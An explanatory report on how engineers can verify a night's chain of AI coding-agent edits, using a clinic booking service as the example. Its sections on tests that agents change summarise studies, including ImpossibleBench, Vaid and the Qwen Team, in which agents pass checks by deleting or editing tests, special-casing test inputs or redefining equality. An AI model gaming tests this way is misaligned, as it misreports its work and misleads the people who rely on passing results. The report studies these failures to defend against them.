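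These results probably overstate the danger in one ordinary edit. The agents were writing whole programs, so the widest gaps are more relevant to faults that build up over many edits. Most of the runs used GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Opus 4.6 or open models of a similar age, and stronger models had smaller gaps. Sion and April had Claude Sonnet 5.5 write three small services from precise specifications. They found no gap, because its programs passed every hidden test in all 15 runs. A strong agent will often get a small, well-specified edit right, but edit 17 was not well specified, since it came from a vague phrase in a plan.

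### Tests that the agent changes

An agent can also make the tests pass by deleting a test, skipping it or loosening what it accepts. Changing a test is sometimes right. If the clinic had a test checking that patients can't move their own appointments, the agent would have to remove it. But after such a change, "all tests pass" refers to a different set of tests, and someone needs to know which ones changed.

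In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often agents cheat when honest work can't pass the tests. They altered the tests in existing benchmarks to contradict the written specification, and told the agents to follow the specification and leave the tests alone. Any pass meant the agent had broken these instructions. GPT-5 passed 54% of the tasks in one set based on real codebases. Some agents edited the tests, while others wrote code that recognised the test's input and returned the answer needed to pass, or redefined "equals" so that every comparison succeeded.

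On a set of simpler problems, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under loose instructions but only 1% of the time when told to stop and report any flawed test.

Those models are more than a year old, but instructions can still affect how newer ones behave. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave newer models the same kind of programming problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, working alone, cheated in 7% of cases. When the instructions included a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted, it cheated in 30 of 68 cases, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 of its cases, even though it could see that the system had accepted another agent's cheat.

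These rates come from tasks designed to be impossible, so they don't measure how often agents cheat in everyday work. But the sentence Vaid added fairly describes many gates and the instruction to keep working until the tests pass.

In *The Verification Horizon*, Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026) used an automated reviewer to examine a small model's attempts during training, on tasks that were mostly possible. The reviewer flagged 3.7% of attempts for tampering with tests or their expected values, 8.3% for tampering with the surrounding evaluation program, and 30% for fitting code to the visible tests. The flagged attempts passed less often than average, perhaps because the team had already closed the easiest loopholes or because the model used such methods when it could not otherwise solve the task.

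### Unstable tests and tests that are too strict

An unstable test can pass on one run and fail on another, even if the code hasn't changed. The result may depend on the date, as it did for one test at Bashi AI, or on which of two operations finishes first.

Suppose edit 17 contains a fault that lets two patients take the same slot if they click at nearly the same moment, and a test for this fault fails in 60% of runs. If the agent may run the test up to three times and stop at the first pass, there is a 78% chance (1 − 0.6³) that the final report will show a pass. An approver therefore needs the result of every attempt, which is why Manji retrieved them all. If a test has both passed and failed on the same revision, either the test or the program is behaving unpredictably, and if it is the program, patients will encounter the problem too.

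Other tests fail correct work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audited SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used benchmark that takes coding tasks from real projects and grades solutions with the projects' tests. An automated filter flagged 286 of its 731 public tasks. AI investigators, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 of them broken. Software engineers, five to a task, judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken and withdrew its earlier recommendation to use it.

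Some of the broken tasks had tests that required details the instructions never mentioned, such as a particular way of building the feature. Others had tests so thin that an incomplete solution could pass. The remaining problems were instructions that left out requirements or pointed towards the wrong behaviour. OpenAI explains that programmers write the tests in a pull request to check one particular change, without considering other ways to solve the problem. The Qwen Team found tests that required a spelling mistake in the output because the original code contained it.

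A failed test is therefore weak evidence against an edit until someone has checked that the test is fair. Overly strict tests also do harm when they pass, because an agent told to pass them will reproduce the spelling mistake, or change a good design for the worse to match what the test's author happened to write.

### Whether maintainers would accept code that passes

In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published a study of how often human reviewers would merge code that had passed its tests. The study used SWE-bench Verified, an older benchmark of the same type. Four active maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 pull requests written by AI agents, nearly all of which had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each one.

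The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. Reviewers disagree about style and standards, so they sometimes reject even good work. METR allowed for this by dividing each model's merge rate by 68%. For instance, if maintainers would merge 34% of a model's fixes, its adjusted rate is 50%.

After this adjustment, the merge rate was about 24 percentage points below the pass rate on the automated tests. Without it, the difference was about 35 points. METR concluded that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the pull requests that passed. Some of the rejected code was merely untidy or ignored the project's conventions, but some broke other parts of the program or failed to solve the original problem.

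METR cautions that the study doesn't show the agents were incapable of producing acceptable code, because they had only one attempt and couldn't respond to comments as a human contributor normally would. The maintainers lacked their usual automated checks and may have recognised some of the human fixes. They were also told to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents. Because the 68% baseline is based on only 47 human fixes, it could plausibly be ten percentage points too high or too low.

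The study's newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so we can infer little about today's agents from the size of the difference.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0*, published in October 2026, is a more recent attempt to measure the same thing. Open-source maintainers wrote the conditions that a solution must meet before they would merge it. Solutions that fail any essential condition score zero, and the rest earn points for quality. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 42.8%. These scores aren't merge rates, and the tasks are harder than METR's, so the two sets of results can't show whether the difference has narrowed. Cognition sells a coding agent, Devin, though other companies' models scored highest on its benchmark.

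Some of the conditions concern faults that the tests for a reported bug could easily miss, such as the same bug in a neighbouring part of the code. Others have nothing to do with what the program does today. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which Claude Opus 4.8 printed the right warnings in the right place but sent the first line through a new function and the rest directly to the screen. This made no difference to the output, but the maintainer's conditions ruled it out because a later change to the function would affect only the first line.

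Maintainers miss things too, so their acceptance isn't proof of correctness. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 merged fixes that coding agents had written to make programs faster. Nine brought no significant gain or made the program slower on its main workload.

### Step 1: Run old and new tests on old and new code

The easiest way to learn more from a pass is to compare the current tests with those at the baseline. The engineer can list every test that the agent deleted, skipped or altered, then run both sets of tests on the code before and after the edit.

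| | Code before the edit | Code after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Tests from the baseline | Should pass | Should pass, unless the request changes that behaviour |
| New tests of changed behaviour | Should fail | Should pass |

An agent usually reports test results only for the code after the edit, using whatever tests remain. Running the baseline's tests on that code exposes any that the agent loosened or removed. For edit 17, these tests should come from revision 0, not revision 16, because the agent could have weakened one in an earlier edit. *SWE-sweep* (2026), a bug-fixing benchmark, applies a similar check to its own tasks by running all the original tests on each reference solution and discarding the task if any fail.

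Running the new tests on the old code shows whether they can detect the problem. If a test for a bug fix passes while the bug is still there, passing again after the fix is no evidence that the bug is gone. Lu and colleagues require agents' tests to fail on the original code. In *Merged, Not Measured*, the tests that came with 17 of 28 merged performance fixes also passed on the unfixed code. That proportion is probably higher than for ordinary bugs, since slow code can still give the right answer.

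The check is less useful for new features. If edit 17 adds a new function, any test that calls it will fail on the old code simply because the function isn't there.

### Step 2: Plant faults

Mutation testing also works for new features. A tool makes a small change to the finished code, called a mutant, and reruns the tests. The mutant is "killed" if any test fails and "survives" if they all pass. A surviving mutant shows that the tests would have missed the same fault if the agent had made it. The mutation score is the share of mutants killed.

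Here are six mutants of edit 17's rule, which allows a move if at least 24 hours remain and the new slot is free:

| Planted fault | Result of the two tests | A test that kills it |
|---|---|---|
| "At least 24" becomes "more than 24" | Both pass | 24 hours, free slot: allow |
| 24 becomes 12 | Both pass | 23 hours, free slot: refuse |
| The slot check disappears | Both pass | 48 hours, taken slot: refuse |
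| The time check disappears | One fails | 2 hours, free slot: refuse |
| "And" becomes "or" | One fails | 2 hours, free slot: refuse |
| "At least 24" becomes "less than 24" | Both fail | 48 hours, free slot: allow |

The original tests kill three of the six, for a score of 50%. One of the survivors would let two patients have the same slot. Adding the three missing tests from the table raises the score to 100%.

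Many teams rely instead on coverage, the share of the code that the tests run. Edit 17's two tests run the whole rule, so its coverage is 100% even though half the mutants survive. Sion and April cite earlier research that found that coverage is a weak guide to how many faults a suite detects, and other research in which killing mutants correlated with detecting real faults.

A perfect score isn't always possible. The service counts in whole hours, so changing "at least 24" to "more than 23" has no effect, and no test could kill that mutant. Someone has to look at the surviving mutants and decide which ones matter. The tool also has to rerun tests for each mutant, so on a large codebase it makes sense to plant faults only in the lines the edit changed.

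Mutation testing can't show that the rule is right. The improved suite includes a test that checks that the code refuses a move with 23 hours left. That is the case of the patient who tries at five on Monday, so the suite now enforces the agent's misreading of "the day before".

### Step 3: Keep some tests from the agent

An agent can't fit its code to a test that it has never seen. In ImpossibleBench, hiding the tests cut cheating to almost nothing, but agents also solved fewer of the ordinary, possible tasks. Giving them read-only access to the tests restored their performance, but they could still write code that recognised particular inputs.

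A reasonable compromise is to give the agent most of the tests as read-only files and keep a few back for the end. The clinic's receptionists could supply ten situations they deal with every week and what should happen in each. The held-back tests must be stored where the agent can't read them. The team should also limit how much it tells the agent about failures, because an agent that gets the full result after every attempt can fit its code to the hidden tests too. Sion and April's method returns an example of what went wrong and the requirement it broke, but not the test's code.

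Showing the agent more of the tests can also help. When Zhao and colleagues added tests of combined features to the visible suite, the gap on one database task fell from 35 points to 9. But the gap grew by 25 points on the C compiler task and barely changed on several others.

Agents also need a way to report that a test is wrong. Zhong and colleagues let them stop and flag a task for human attention, which cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and cut the rate for o3, another OpenAI model, from 49% to 12%. This option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. A flag in the morning's report would be far more useful to the clinic's engineer than a pass obtained by altering a test.

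### Step 4: Have a separate agent write tests from the specification

The step that takes the most work is giving the specification to a second agent, the verifier, which hasn't seen the first agent's conversation, code or tests. The verifier may still misread the specification, but it doesn't start from the first agent's misreading. Safety standards have long required similar independence between human teams.

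Sion and April tested this idea in October 2026. They used three small services, one for documents and payments, one for room bookings and one for equipment loans, each with ten written requirements. They wrote the first service themselves, and AI models from two other companies wrote the specifications, faults and hidden tests for the others. The three services had 46 planted faults in total, all of which passed a small set of visible tests. Claude Sonnet 5.5 built each service five times and wrote its own tests. The researchers then compared how many of the planted faults Claude's tests and a verifier's tests each detected.

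The main verifier was the same model as the builder, run in a new session that shared nothing with the builder's. It first wrote tests from the specification alone, then read the code and added more, partly in response to mutants that had survived. Its tests detected 95.4% of the faults on average, compared with 85.1% for the builder's own. Eleven faults were easier for the verifier to detect, one was easier for the builder, and 34 showed no difference. A split that uneven would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.006, after correction for two comparisons). Most of the detection came from the tests the verifier wrote before it saw any code.

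The builder's code was correct every time, but its tests were weaker than the verifier's because they left out some subtle cases that the code handled. For example, the code tied certain payment records to the user and not to the login session. When a planted fault broke such a link, the builder's tests detected it in none of ten chances and the verifier's in six. This matters less for the edit under approval than for later edits, which could break the untested behaviour and still pass.

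Some of the gain may come from more testing rather than from the fresh context. The verifier used about 126,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) for each service, on top of the builder's work, and no condition had the builder put the same extra effort into improving its own tests. The gain also varied between services, with none on the loans service.

When Sion and April used GPT-5.5 as the verifier, its tests detected 85.1% of the faults, the same as the builder's own tests. Many people would expect a model from a different company to do better because it was trained differently, but thirteen faults were easier for the Claude verifier to detect and none were easier for GPT-5.5. The study compared only one pair of models, and GPT-5.5 used little more than half as many tokens, so the result may reflect ability or effort more than the change of company. It doesn't show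 that a second company's model never helps.

It does fit an older result about human programmers. In an experiment that Sion and April cite, Knight and Leveson found that programmers who had separately written versions of the same program tended to go wrong on the same inputs. Two verifiers that each miss 10% of faults would together miss only 1% if their misses were unrelated, but they can miss as many as 10% if they tend to miss the same faults. The builder's tests and both companies' verifiers missed one planted fault in the loans service in all five runs.

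Between 0.7% and 2.3% of the verifiers' tests were false oracles, meaning they rejected correct behaviour, mostly by requiring something the specification had left open. Of the 323 verifier tests that had seemed wrong, 282 were valid tests that the researchers' own software had run incorrectly and reported as failures. In one run, the builder recognised the problem, said so and left its code alone.

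Because of these errors, a gate that required every test to pass would have blocked a correct program in 14 of 15 cases with the two-phase Claude verifier. With the software repaired, the gate would still have blocked 8, and removing every test that failed on the reference program would have left 2. An approver therefore needs to see which tests failed and whether the builder disputes them. The study can't show how often such a gate would stop a bad program, because the builder never produced one.

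The verifier also helped by reporting unclear points in the specification. When it worked from the specification alone, it reported at least one in 91% of runs, including some that the researchers had left open on purpose. It still missed others, such as whether an administrator may read every user's documents. At the clinic, a verifier that read the plan might well have reported that it was unclear whether "the day before" meant 24 hours, and the manager could have clarified this before the engineer had to approve anything.

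## Judging what has accumulated across the chain

An escaped fault is one that remains even though every test passed. Good tests can make such a fault unlikely in any single edit. But the clinic's engineer has to accept 50 edits together, and a small risk in each edit can add up to a large one over a whole night's work.

### How a small risk compounds

Suppose that 10% of the agent's edits contain a fault and that the tests miss 20% of faults. Each edit then has a 2% chance (0.10 × 0.20) of introducing a fault that the tests miss. If the edits are independent, the chance that none of the 50 introduces such a fault is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. Revision 50 therefore has about a 64% chance of containing at least one, even though the suite passed 50 times.

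If the engineer's final review finds half of the escaped faults, the risk per edit falls to 1%, but the chance that at least one fault remains across 50 edits is still about 39% (1 − 0.99⁵⁰).

| Edits in the chain | Chance of an escaped fault | Chance after a review that finds half | Pairs of edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 10% | 45 |
| 25 | 40% | 22% | 300 |
| 50 | 64% | 39% | 1,225 |
| 100 | 87% | 63% | 4,950 |

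The 10% and 20% are assumptions, and a team with its own figures should use those. A team can also start with an acceptable overall risk and calculate how reliable each edit must be. Bringing the chance down to 5% for 50 edits requires a risk of about 0.1% per edit. If the agent still got one edit in ten wrong, the tests would have to catch 99% of the faults.

None of this includes faults that arise only when two edits are combined. Fifty edits form 1,225 pairs (50 × 49 ÷ 2), and doubling the length of a chain roughly quadruples the number of pairs. Most pairs change unrelated parts of the program and can't affect each other. But if one pair in a thousand conflicted in a way that the tests missed, there would be a 71% chance of at least one such conflict. Splitting the work into a stack of four pull requests doesn't help much, because 925 of the 1,225 pairs combine edits from different pull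 requests, so no single diff shows both.

### When faults share a cause

Real faults are often not independent. If the agent takes "the day before" to mean 24 hours earlier in edit 17, it may well do the same when it builds the calendar page and when it schedules the reminders.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that the 50 edits fall into ten groups of five, and each group is either all faulty or all sound. Each edit still has a 2% risk and the average is still one escaped fault per night, but the chance that any fault escapes falls from 64% to 18% (1 − 0.98¹⁰). When faults do escape, there are at least five. An engineer who finds one fault should therefore find out what caused it and check the other edits for the same cause.

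The checks are also weaker when faults share a cause. The tests may miss 20% of faults on average, but they will miss nearly all faults that come from a misreading the agent also wrote into the tests. The engineer reviewing the edits has to find half of the faults the tests miss, but can't recognise a departure from the plan without having seen it.

Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, measured how failures build up. They gave ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 280 chains of 20 consecutive requests from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. The agent handled each request in a new conversation, starting from the code it had left after the previous request. Hidden tests then checked that request and all the earlier ones, but the agent never learned the results.

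The models failed between 3% and 6% of requests, and this rate did not fall along the chain. At 3%, a model would complete 20 independent requests without a failure 54% of the time, and at 6%, 29% of the time. The models' actual rates of finishing without a failure ranged from 28% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 56% for Claude Opus 5.5. The average was 39%, or 51% when the researchers counted only the failures that remained in the final code. These requests were larger than most of the clinic's edits, with a median of 73 changed lines in the developers' version, but the results suggest that an assumed risk of 2% per edit is not excessive.

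The failures also clustered in certain chains. If the models had failed independently of one another, all ten would have failed on fewer than one chain at the first attempt. In fact, all ten did so on 16% of the chains, and all ten completed another 16%. Much depends on whether a chain contains one of the hard requests, so the average rate is a poor guide to any particular chain.

### Three reasonable edits and a double booking

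At revision 0, the clinic's service has two safeguards against double booking. Before it saves an appointment, the booking rule checks the database to see whether the slot is free. The database itself also refuses to store two appointments with the same clinician and start time. The service handles one booking request at a time. Overnight, the agent makes these three edits among the 50:

- **Edit 8** removes the database's refusal. When a patient moves an appointment, the service now keeps the old entry, marked "moved", and that entry would otherwise block the old slot for everybody else. The booking rule ignores moved entries and still refuses slots that are really taken.
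- **Edit 22** removes some duplicated code. The booking rule and the calendar page each had their own function for finding free slots, and the agent makes the rule use the calendar's. At this point that function reads the database every time.
- **Edit 33** makes the calendar faster by having its function remember the free slots for five minutes. A patient may briefly see a slot that has just gone, which seems harmless because the booking rule should refuse it.

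A competent reviewer could accept any of these. Any two of them are also safe together:

| Edits present | What stops a second booking of the same slot |
|---|---|
| 8 and 22 | The booking rule, through a function that reads the current database |
| 8 and 33 | The booking rule's own check of the database |
| 22 and 33 | The database |
| 8, 22 and 33 | Nothing, for up to five minutes |

In revision 50, the function stores a list of free slots when a patient opens the calendar at 9:00. At 9:01 she books Tuesday at 10:00. At 9:03 another patient requests the same slot. The booking rule checks the stored list, which still shows the slot as free, and saves a second appointment.

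The suite has a test for double booking. It places an appointment in an empty database, tries to book the same slot and checks that the service refuses. The test passes on all 50 revisions because each test starts the service afresh. With no stored list, the function has to read the database, and the rule gives the right answer. To expose the fault, a test would have to open the calendar, book a slot and then book it again within five minutes. The agent has no obvious reason to write that test for any of the three edits.

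Checking every pair of edits wouldn't have found this fault, and checking every group of three would take 19,600 checks for 50 edits. It is more practical to test directly that no two current appointments share a clinician and a time. A program can generate thousands of random sequences in which patients view the calendar, book, move and cancel, and check this after every step. It would soon find a sequence that causes a double booking in revision 50 but not in revision 0.

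### Building on earlier edits

Each edit is the starting point for the next, so an agent that leaves behind awkward or faulty code may do worse on later edits. To measure this, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built the SWE-Maintain benchmark in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* It contains 100 sequences of three real changes from the histories of 50 Python projects. For the second and third change in each sequence, an agent did the same task twice, once starting from the developers' earlier changes and once from its own. The researchers checked the results with hidden tests. Five coding systems, each running on two models, produced 1,996 pairs of attempts.

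Pan and colleagues found that agents' success rate was 5.6 percentage points lower when they built on their own earlier work than when they built on the developers' code (95% interval 4.1 to 7.2). On the first change, where both runs started from the same code, the run that would build on the agents' own work scored 1.8 points higher, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the later gap. When the tests from earlier tasks also had to pass, the success rate was 33.6% on the developers' code and 19.6% on the agents' own.

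They then split the pairs according to whether the agent's starting code passed the tests from earlier tasks. It did not pass them in 1,349 of the 1,996 pairs. Agents starting from that code got every test to pass 1.9% of the time, compared with 23.7% when they started from the developers' code. Part of that gap is inevitable, because the agents would have had to repair faults that nobody had told them about. But their success rate on the new task itself was also 7.6 percentage points lower.

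In the other 647 pairs, the disadvantage disappeared. Agents succeeded 56.6% of the time on their own code and 54.3% on the developers' code. Without the tasks that an earlier change had already solved, and some that the researchers couldn't check, agents did 2.7 points better on their own code, with an interval from −0.5 to 6.1. On the new task alone, they did 1.1 points worse on their own code, with an interval from −3.8 to 1.6, so a small real disadvantage is possible.

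The tasks were small, with a median of 17 changed lines in the developers' version, and neither model was among the strongest of late 2026. Cuadron and Gupta found a similar result with stronger models. When all the earlier work had passed its hidden tests, models did about one point worse on their own code than on the developers'. The drop was clearer for three of the eleven models compared, including Claude Opus 5, at 3 to 4 points.

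Models failed the next request far more often after a failure that nobody had pointed out. This is partly because hard requests tend to come together. To account for this, Cuadron and Gupta had three models attempt the same requests starting from the developers' code. GPT-6 Astra failed 28.5% of the requests when they followed its own undetected mistake and 13.5% when it started from the developers' code. For Kimi K3, the figures were 25.0% and 5.6%. Claude Fable 5 showed a smaller difference, which could be due to chance.

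The first failure in a chain was most often a regression, usually in something the agent had built itself. These proportions are approximate because an AI model classified the failures. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol had to make a set of Python decorators, which are functions that wrap other functions, work when stacked. It searched the project's history for existing behaviour to preserve, saw that the decorators had been added only in the latest commit, and concluded that it was free to redesign them. It had written that commit itself, in a conversation it could no longer see, and the redesign broke two of the tests for that earlier request. The case shows how an agent that starts each task afresh can treat its own recent work as disposable.

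### What a green suite leaves unknown

The failures in both experiments were on hidden tests. The agents had normally run their own tests and treated the work as finished. At the clinic, every revision has passed the visible suite, and the engineer needs to know whether revision 50 is more like the 647 cases or the 1,349.

A test suite that keeps passing does rule out some of these problems. In 28% of the cases where Pan and colleagues found earlier tests failing, the agent had produced no usable change for the preceding task, which the clinic's agent would probably have noticed. In another 26%, the tests relied on names or function signatures that the agent's code didn't have, in some cases perhaps only because the agent had chosen a different name from the developers. But in 38%, the code ran and gave wrong answers. That can happen even when every test passes, if none of them checks those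 answers, and agents starting from such code still solved the next task 4.4 points less often.

The encouraging result was that agents can safely build on their own work if earlier behaviour is intact, but revision 50's passing test suite doesn't show that it is. Pan and colleagues knew it was intact because they had tests that the agent hadn't written and couldn't see. The clinic could get some of the same evidence by running the ten situations its receptionists supplied on revisions 12, 28, 41 and 50. If revision 12 handles a situation correctly and revision 28 doesn't, the fault lies somewhere in the booking rules or in how they fit the new database.

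Leaving earlier tests where the agent can run them also helps. When Cuadron and Gupta added the tests for completed requests to the codebase, the two models with comparable results had success rates 4 to 5 points higher on the next request. Some of the gain came from names in the tests that the next request happened to need.

A repair can be correct when it is made and pass even hidden tests, yet be too narrow to support later changes. In one of Pan and colleagues' sequences, the developers of a scheduling library had made it work with Python 3 by defining two missing names once, for the whole file. Claude Code, running on a DeepSeek model, instead rewrote only the lines that used those names at the time. Its version passed the hidden tests for that task and the next one. Later changes from the project's history then added code that relied on the two names, and on the third task 8 of 10 tests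 failed in code unrelated to the request.

### Decline that tests don't measure

Code can also get worse without behaving differently. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 36 programming problems divided into 196 checkpoints. At each checkpoint the agent received a new specification and the code it had written so far, but no tests and no record of earlier conversations. One problem first asks for a tool that searches Python files and eventually requires it to support six languages, so an agent that has scattered Python-specific code through the program has a lot to rewrite.

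The researchers tracked two measures. Erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions that are already complex. It uses cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a function and goes up by one with each simple branch. The formulas are:

- mass of a function = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)
- erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10 ÷ mass of all functions

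Suppose part of the booking service has three functions at revision 0, with complexities of 9, 5 and 5 and lengths of 25, 25 and 16 lines. Their masses are 45, 25 and 20, and erosion is zero because none has a complexity above 10. Overnight the agent adds three branches to the first function, which raises its complexity to 12 and its length to 36 lines. Its mass is now 72, and erosion rises to 72 ÷ 117, or 0.62. Erosion rises this much because the function crossed the cut-off at 10, so the measure is better for comparing trends over many runs than for judging one chain.

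Verbosity is the fraction of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. A line that does both counts once.

Erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one run, the main function in Claude Opus 4.7's code grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, partly because the agent gave each of seven options its own copy of the same two branches. Erosion averaged 0.68 in the agents' code and 0.34 in 473 open-source Python projects, where it rose in 53% of the projects' histories. The two groups aren't fully comparable, because the agents were adding whole features to new programs, while many of the projects were mature.

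Telling the agent to avoid such habits produced tidier code from the start, but it stopped the decline only with GPT-5.4. Under those instructions, GPT-5.5 passed 9.2% of checkpoints instead of 14.8%.

That 14.8% was the best score in the original study, counting a checkpoint only if all the earlier tests passed too. Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, the scoreboard run by a company that helped to fund the work, has results for newer models. These are each model's runs with the highest pass rate:

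| Model | Checkpoints passed | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 16.3% | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 14.8% | 0.70 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 14.3% | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 13.3% | 0.47 | 0.24 |

Pass rates have barely changed, though they are a strict measure because one early mistake can fail every later checkpoint. GPT-6 Astra's code is about half as verbose as GPT-5.5's, but erosion shows no clear improvement. The models ran at different effort settings, which affects the comparison, since Claude Opus 5.5's erosion was only 0.50 at a higher setting. The scoreboard gives one average for each run, so it can't show whether the newer models' code still gets worse from one checkpoint to the next.

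This decline seems to conflict with Pan and colleagues' finding that agents do no worse on their own code when its tests pass. The length of the chains may explain some of the difference. Pan and colleagues' agents made three small changes to programs that developers had designed, while Orlanski and colleagues' agents designed their own programs and then extended them up to seven times. The two groups also measured different things. Orlanski and colleagues recorded the decline but did not isolate its effect on later success. Pan and colleagues tested whether six properties of an agent's change, such as its size and complexity, were linked to failure on the next task. They found no link, but they had only 36 such failures, so they could easily have missed a moderate effect.

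It matters more to an approver that the next worker in all these experiments was another agent. An agent can take in a 240-line function in seconds, but a person may not be able to do so in time to decide before noon whether it is correct. Pan and colleagues advise protecting later maintenance by keeping the tests passing rather than by reviewing the style or structure of agents' code. That is sensible where agents will do all the later work, but the clinic's engineer still has to read some of the code, and erosion makes that slower.

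### Evidence on technical debt

Technical debt is the extra work that shortcuts in code create later. In *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt*, Coppola, Esposito and colleagues (2026) plan to compare the debt that AI agents and people create. They have published their design and hypotheses but have no results yet. They will restore projects to their state just before past fixes, have agents write their own fixes, and compare both versions with static analysis tools, which examine code without running it. They will draw on a collection of 450 projects and 628,000 reported issues, and use only human fixes from before 2021, to avoid any written by AI.

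Coppola and colleagues will estimate how debt builds up over several releases by adding the differences from individual fixes to the projects' real measurements. Every agent fix starts from the developers' code, never from an earlier agent fix, so the method assumes, as they acknowledge, that the effects are independent and add up. Their study, like the 64% calculation, therefore won't capture interactions such as the one that caused the double booking.

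In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) examined 302,600 commits (saved changes) whose records named an AI tool, from 6,299 GitHub projects. They ran the same static analysis tools on the code before and after each commit, and counted a problem as new only if it appeared on a line the commit had changed.

Depending on the assistant, between 7.5% and 14.8% of commits introduced at least one problem. Even at the lower rate, 50 independent commits would have a 98% chance of adding at least one. Most would be minor, since 89% of the problems were code smells, which are signs of poor design but not necessarily of wrong behaviour. But 22.7% of the tracked problems were still in the latest version of the project. The rest were gone, sometimes because programmers had deleted or rewritten the code for reasons other than fixing them. The data run only to March 2026 and leave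 out AI-written code that nobody labelled as such, so the rates may not hold for today's agents.

### Comparing the two ends of the chain

An engineer who looks at one edit at a time will miss much of what accumulates, and so should also compare revision 50 directly with revision 0, the baseline. Nobody has tested the following procedure as a whole, but the experiments support several parts of it.

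The engineer can compare behaviour by running the same actions, including random sequences, on both revisions and listing every difference in the results. Each difference should be traceable to the plan. Differences in moving appointments and receiving reminders are expected because the plan added those features, but two patients getting the same slot is not part of the plan.

**The engineer needs to rerun every test that the team or the agent ever accepted.** For a chain of 50 edits, this means collecting the tests from all 51 revisions, including earlier versions of any that the agent rewrote, and running them on revision 50. The suites from revisions 0 and 50 are not enough, because both would miss a test that edit 14 added and edit 40 deleted.

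Some tests for earlier requests will fail because the code was meant to change. By the end of Cuadron and Gupta's chains, the developers' own later changes had made about a quarter of the tests for earlier requests obsolete. The agent can suggest why a test no longer applies, but a person should decide whether it does, because a real regression looks the same in the test results.

**List what has changed around the code.** Three lists are short enough to read in full even when the diff is not:

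- tests that the agent added, altered, skipped or deleted;
- permissions, meaning what the service may now read, run or contact, along with any safeguards that have gone;
- dependencies, the outside libraries that the service uses, with their versions.

At the clinic, the second list would show that the database no longer blocks duplicate appointments, which should prompt the engineer to ask what prevents them now. The list would also show whether the new reminder code can read patients' medical notes when it needs only names, phone numbers and times. Tests rarely reveal excess access, because the program works just as well with it. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, GitHub Copilot wrote a command that worked but could let an attacker run their own commands if user input ever reached it. A later commit removed the risk.

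**The engineer can run static analysis on both revisions.** Liu and colleagues' method works for a whole chain as well as for one commit. The tools will also list functions that have become much longer or more complex since the baseline, and the engineer can ask the agent to simplify those before anyone reads them.

### Limiting the length of a chain

A team can use this arithmetic to set an initial limit on chain length. If it will accept a 20% chance of an escaped fault before the final review, and the risk per edit is 2%, a chain can have 11 edits. If the risk per edit is 1%, it can have 22. No experiment has established the right length, which depends on how much harm a fault could do.

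Dividing 50 edits into five shorter chains removes faults only if somebody checks the code at each break and the agent repairs what they find before continuing. The best places to stop are where later edits depend heavily on the code already written. At the clinic, these are after the database changes and again after the booking rules.

Nobody at the clinic is awake at those points, but an automatic check can stop the agent if it uses tests that the agent can't read. Cuadron and Gupta tried the simplest version. After each failed request, the agent got a single message saying that verification had failed and one chance to repair the work. This raised the share of chains completed from 51% to 59%. After a successful repair, the next request failed no more often than after correct work. But the repairs also raised the share of chains with a regression by 3 to 9 percentage points, so the whole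 set of tests has to run again after each repair.

Telling the agent which tests had failed helped as much as about three rounds of the bare message, but it also makes it easier for the agent to fit its code to those tests. Rare false alarms did little harm. When the researchers wrongly rejected one in ten correct pieces of work, completion fell by at most 2 points. A person who suspects a problem can therefore send the work back without being certain.

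The baseline should move forward only for code that somebody has examined. If the engineer approves revision 50 after reading only the booking rules, the next comparison should still cover the database changes since revision 0. Otherwise a series of small approvals can make the service very different from anything a person has checked, which is also a concern with regulated products.

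## Choosing what a person reads and what agents review

The clinic's engineer opens the request at 8:30 and has until 11:30 to decide. Suppose the 50 edits changed 3,000 lines in total, but the combined diff from revision 0 to revision 50 has only 2,400 because later edits rewrote some of the earlier work. The engineer could read every edit, read only the combined diff, or judge the plan and the test evidence without reading any code. Other agents could do some or all of the reading, and the engineer could choose how to review each edit based on its risk.

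### How much a person can read

In 2006, the review-tool maker SmartBear published a much-cited study of about 2,500 code reviews at Cisco and advised reading no faster than about 500 lines an hour, for no more than 60 to 90 minutes at a time. At 400 lines an hour, the engineer would need seven and a half hours to read the separate edits, or six to read the combined diff. In three hours without a break, the engineer could read 1,200 lines.

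Careful readers miss faults too. Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, summarises research from before coding agents existed. At Microsoft in 2013, Bacchelli and Bird found that people wanted reviews to catch defects, but most comments concerned style, small improvements and what the author had intended. In 2015, Czerwonka and colleagues concluded that Microsoft's reviews rarely caught deep logic errors and were more useful for sharing knowledge and keeping code maintainable.

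Google reviews essentially every change before merging it. The process is light, usually involving one reviewer and a small change, but developers at large companies still spend 10 to 15% of their working hours on reviews, according to Monperrus.

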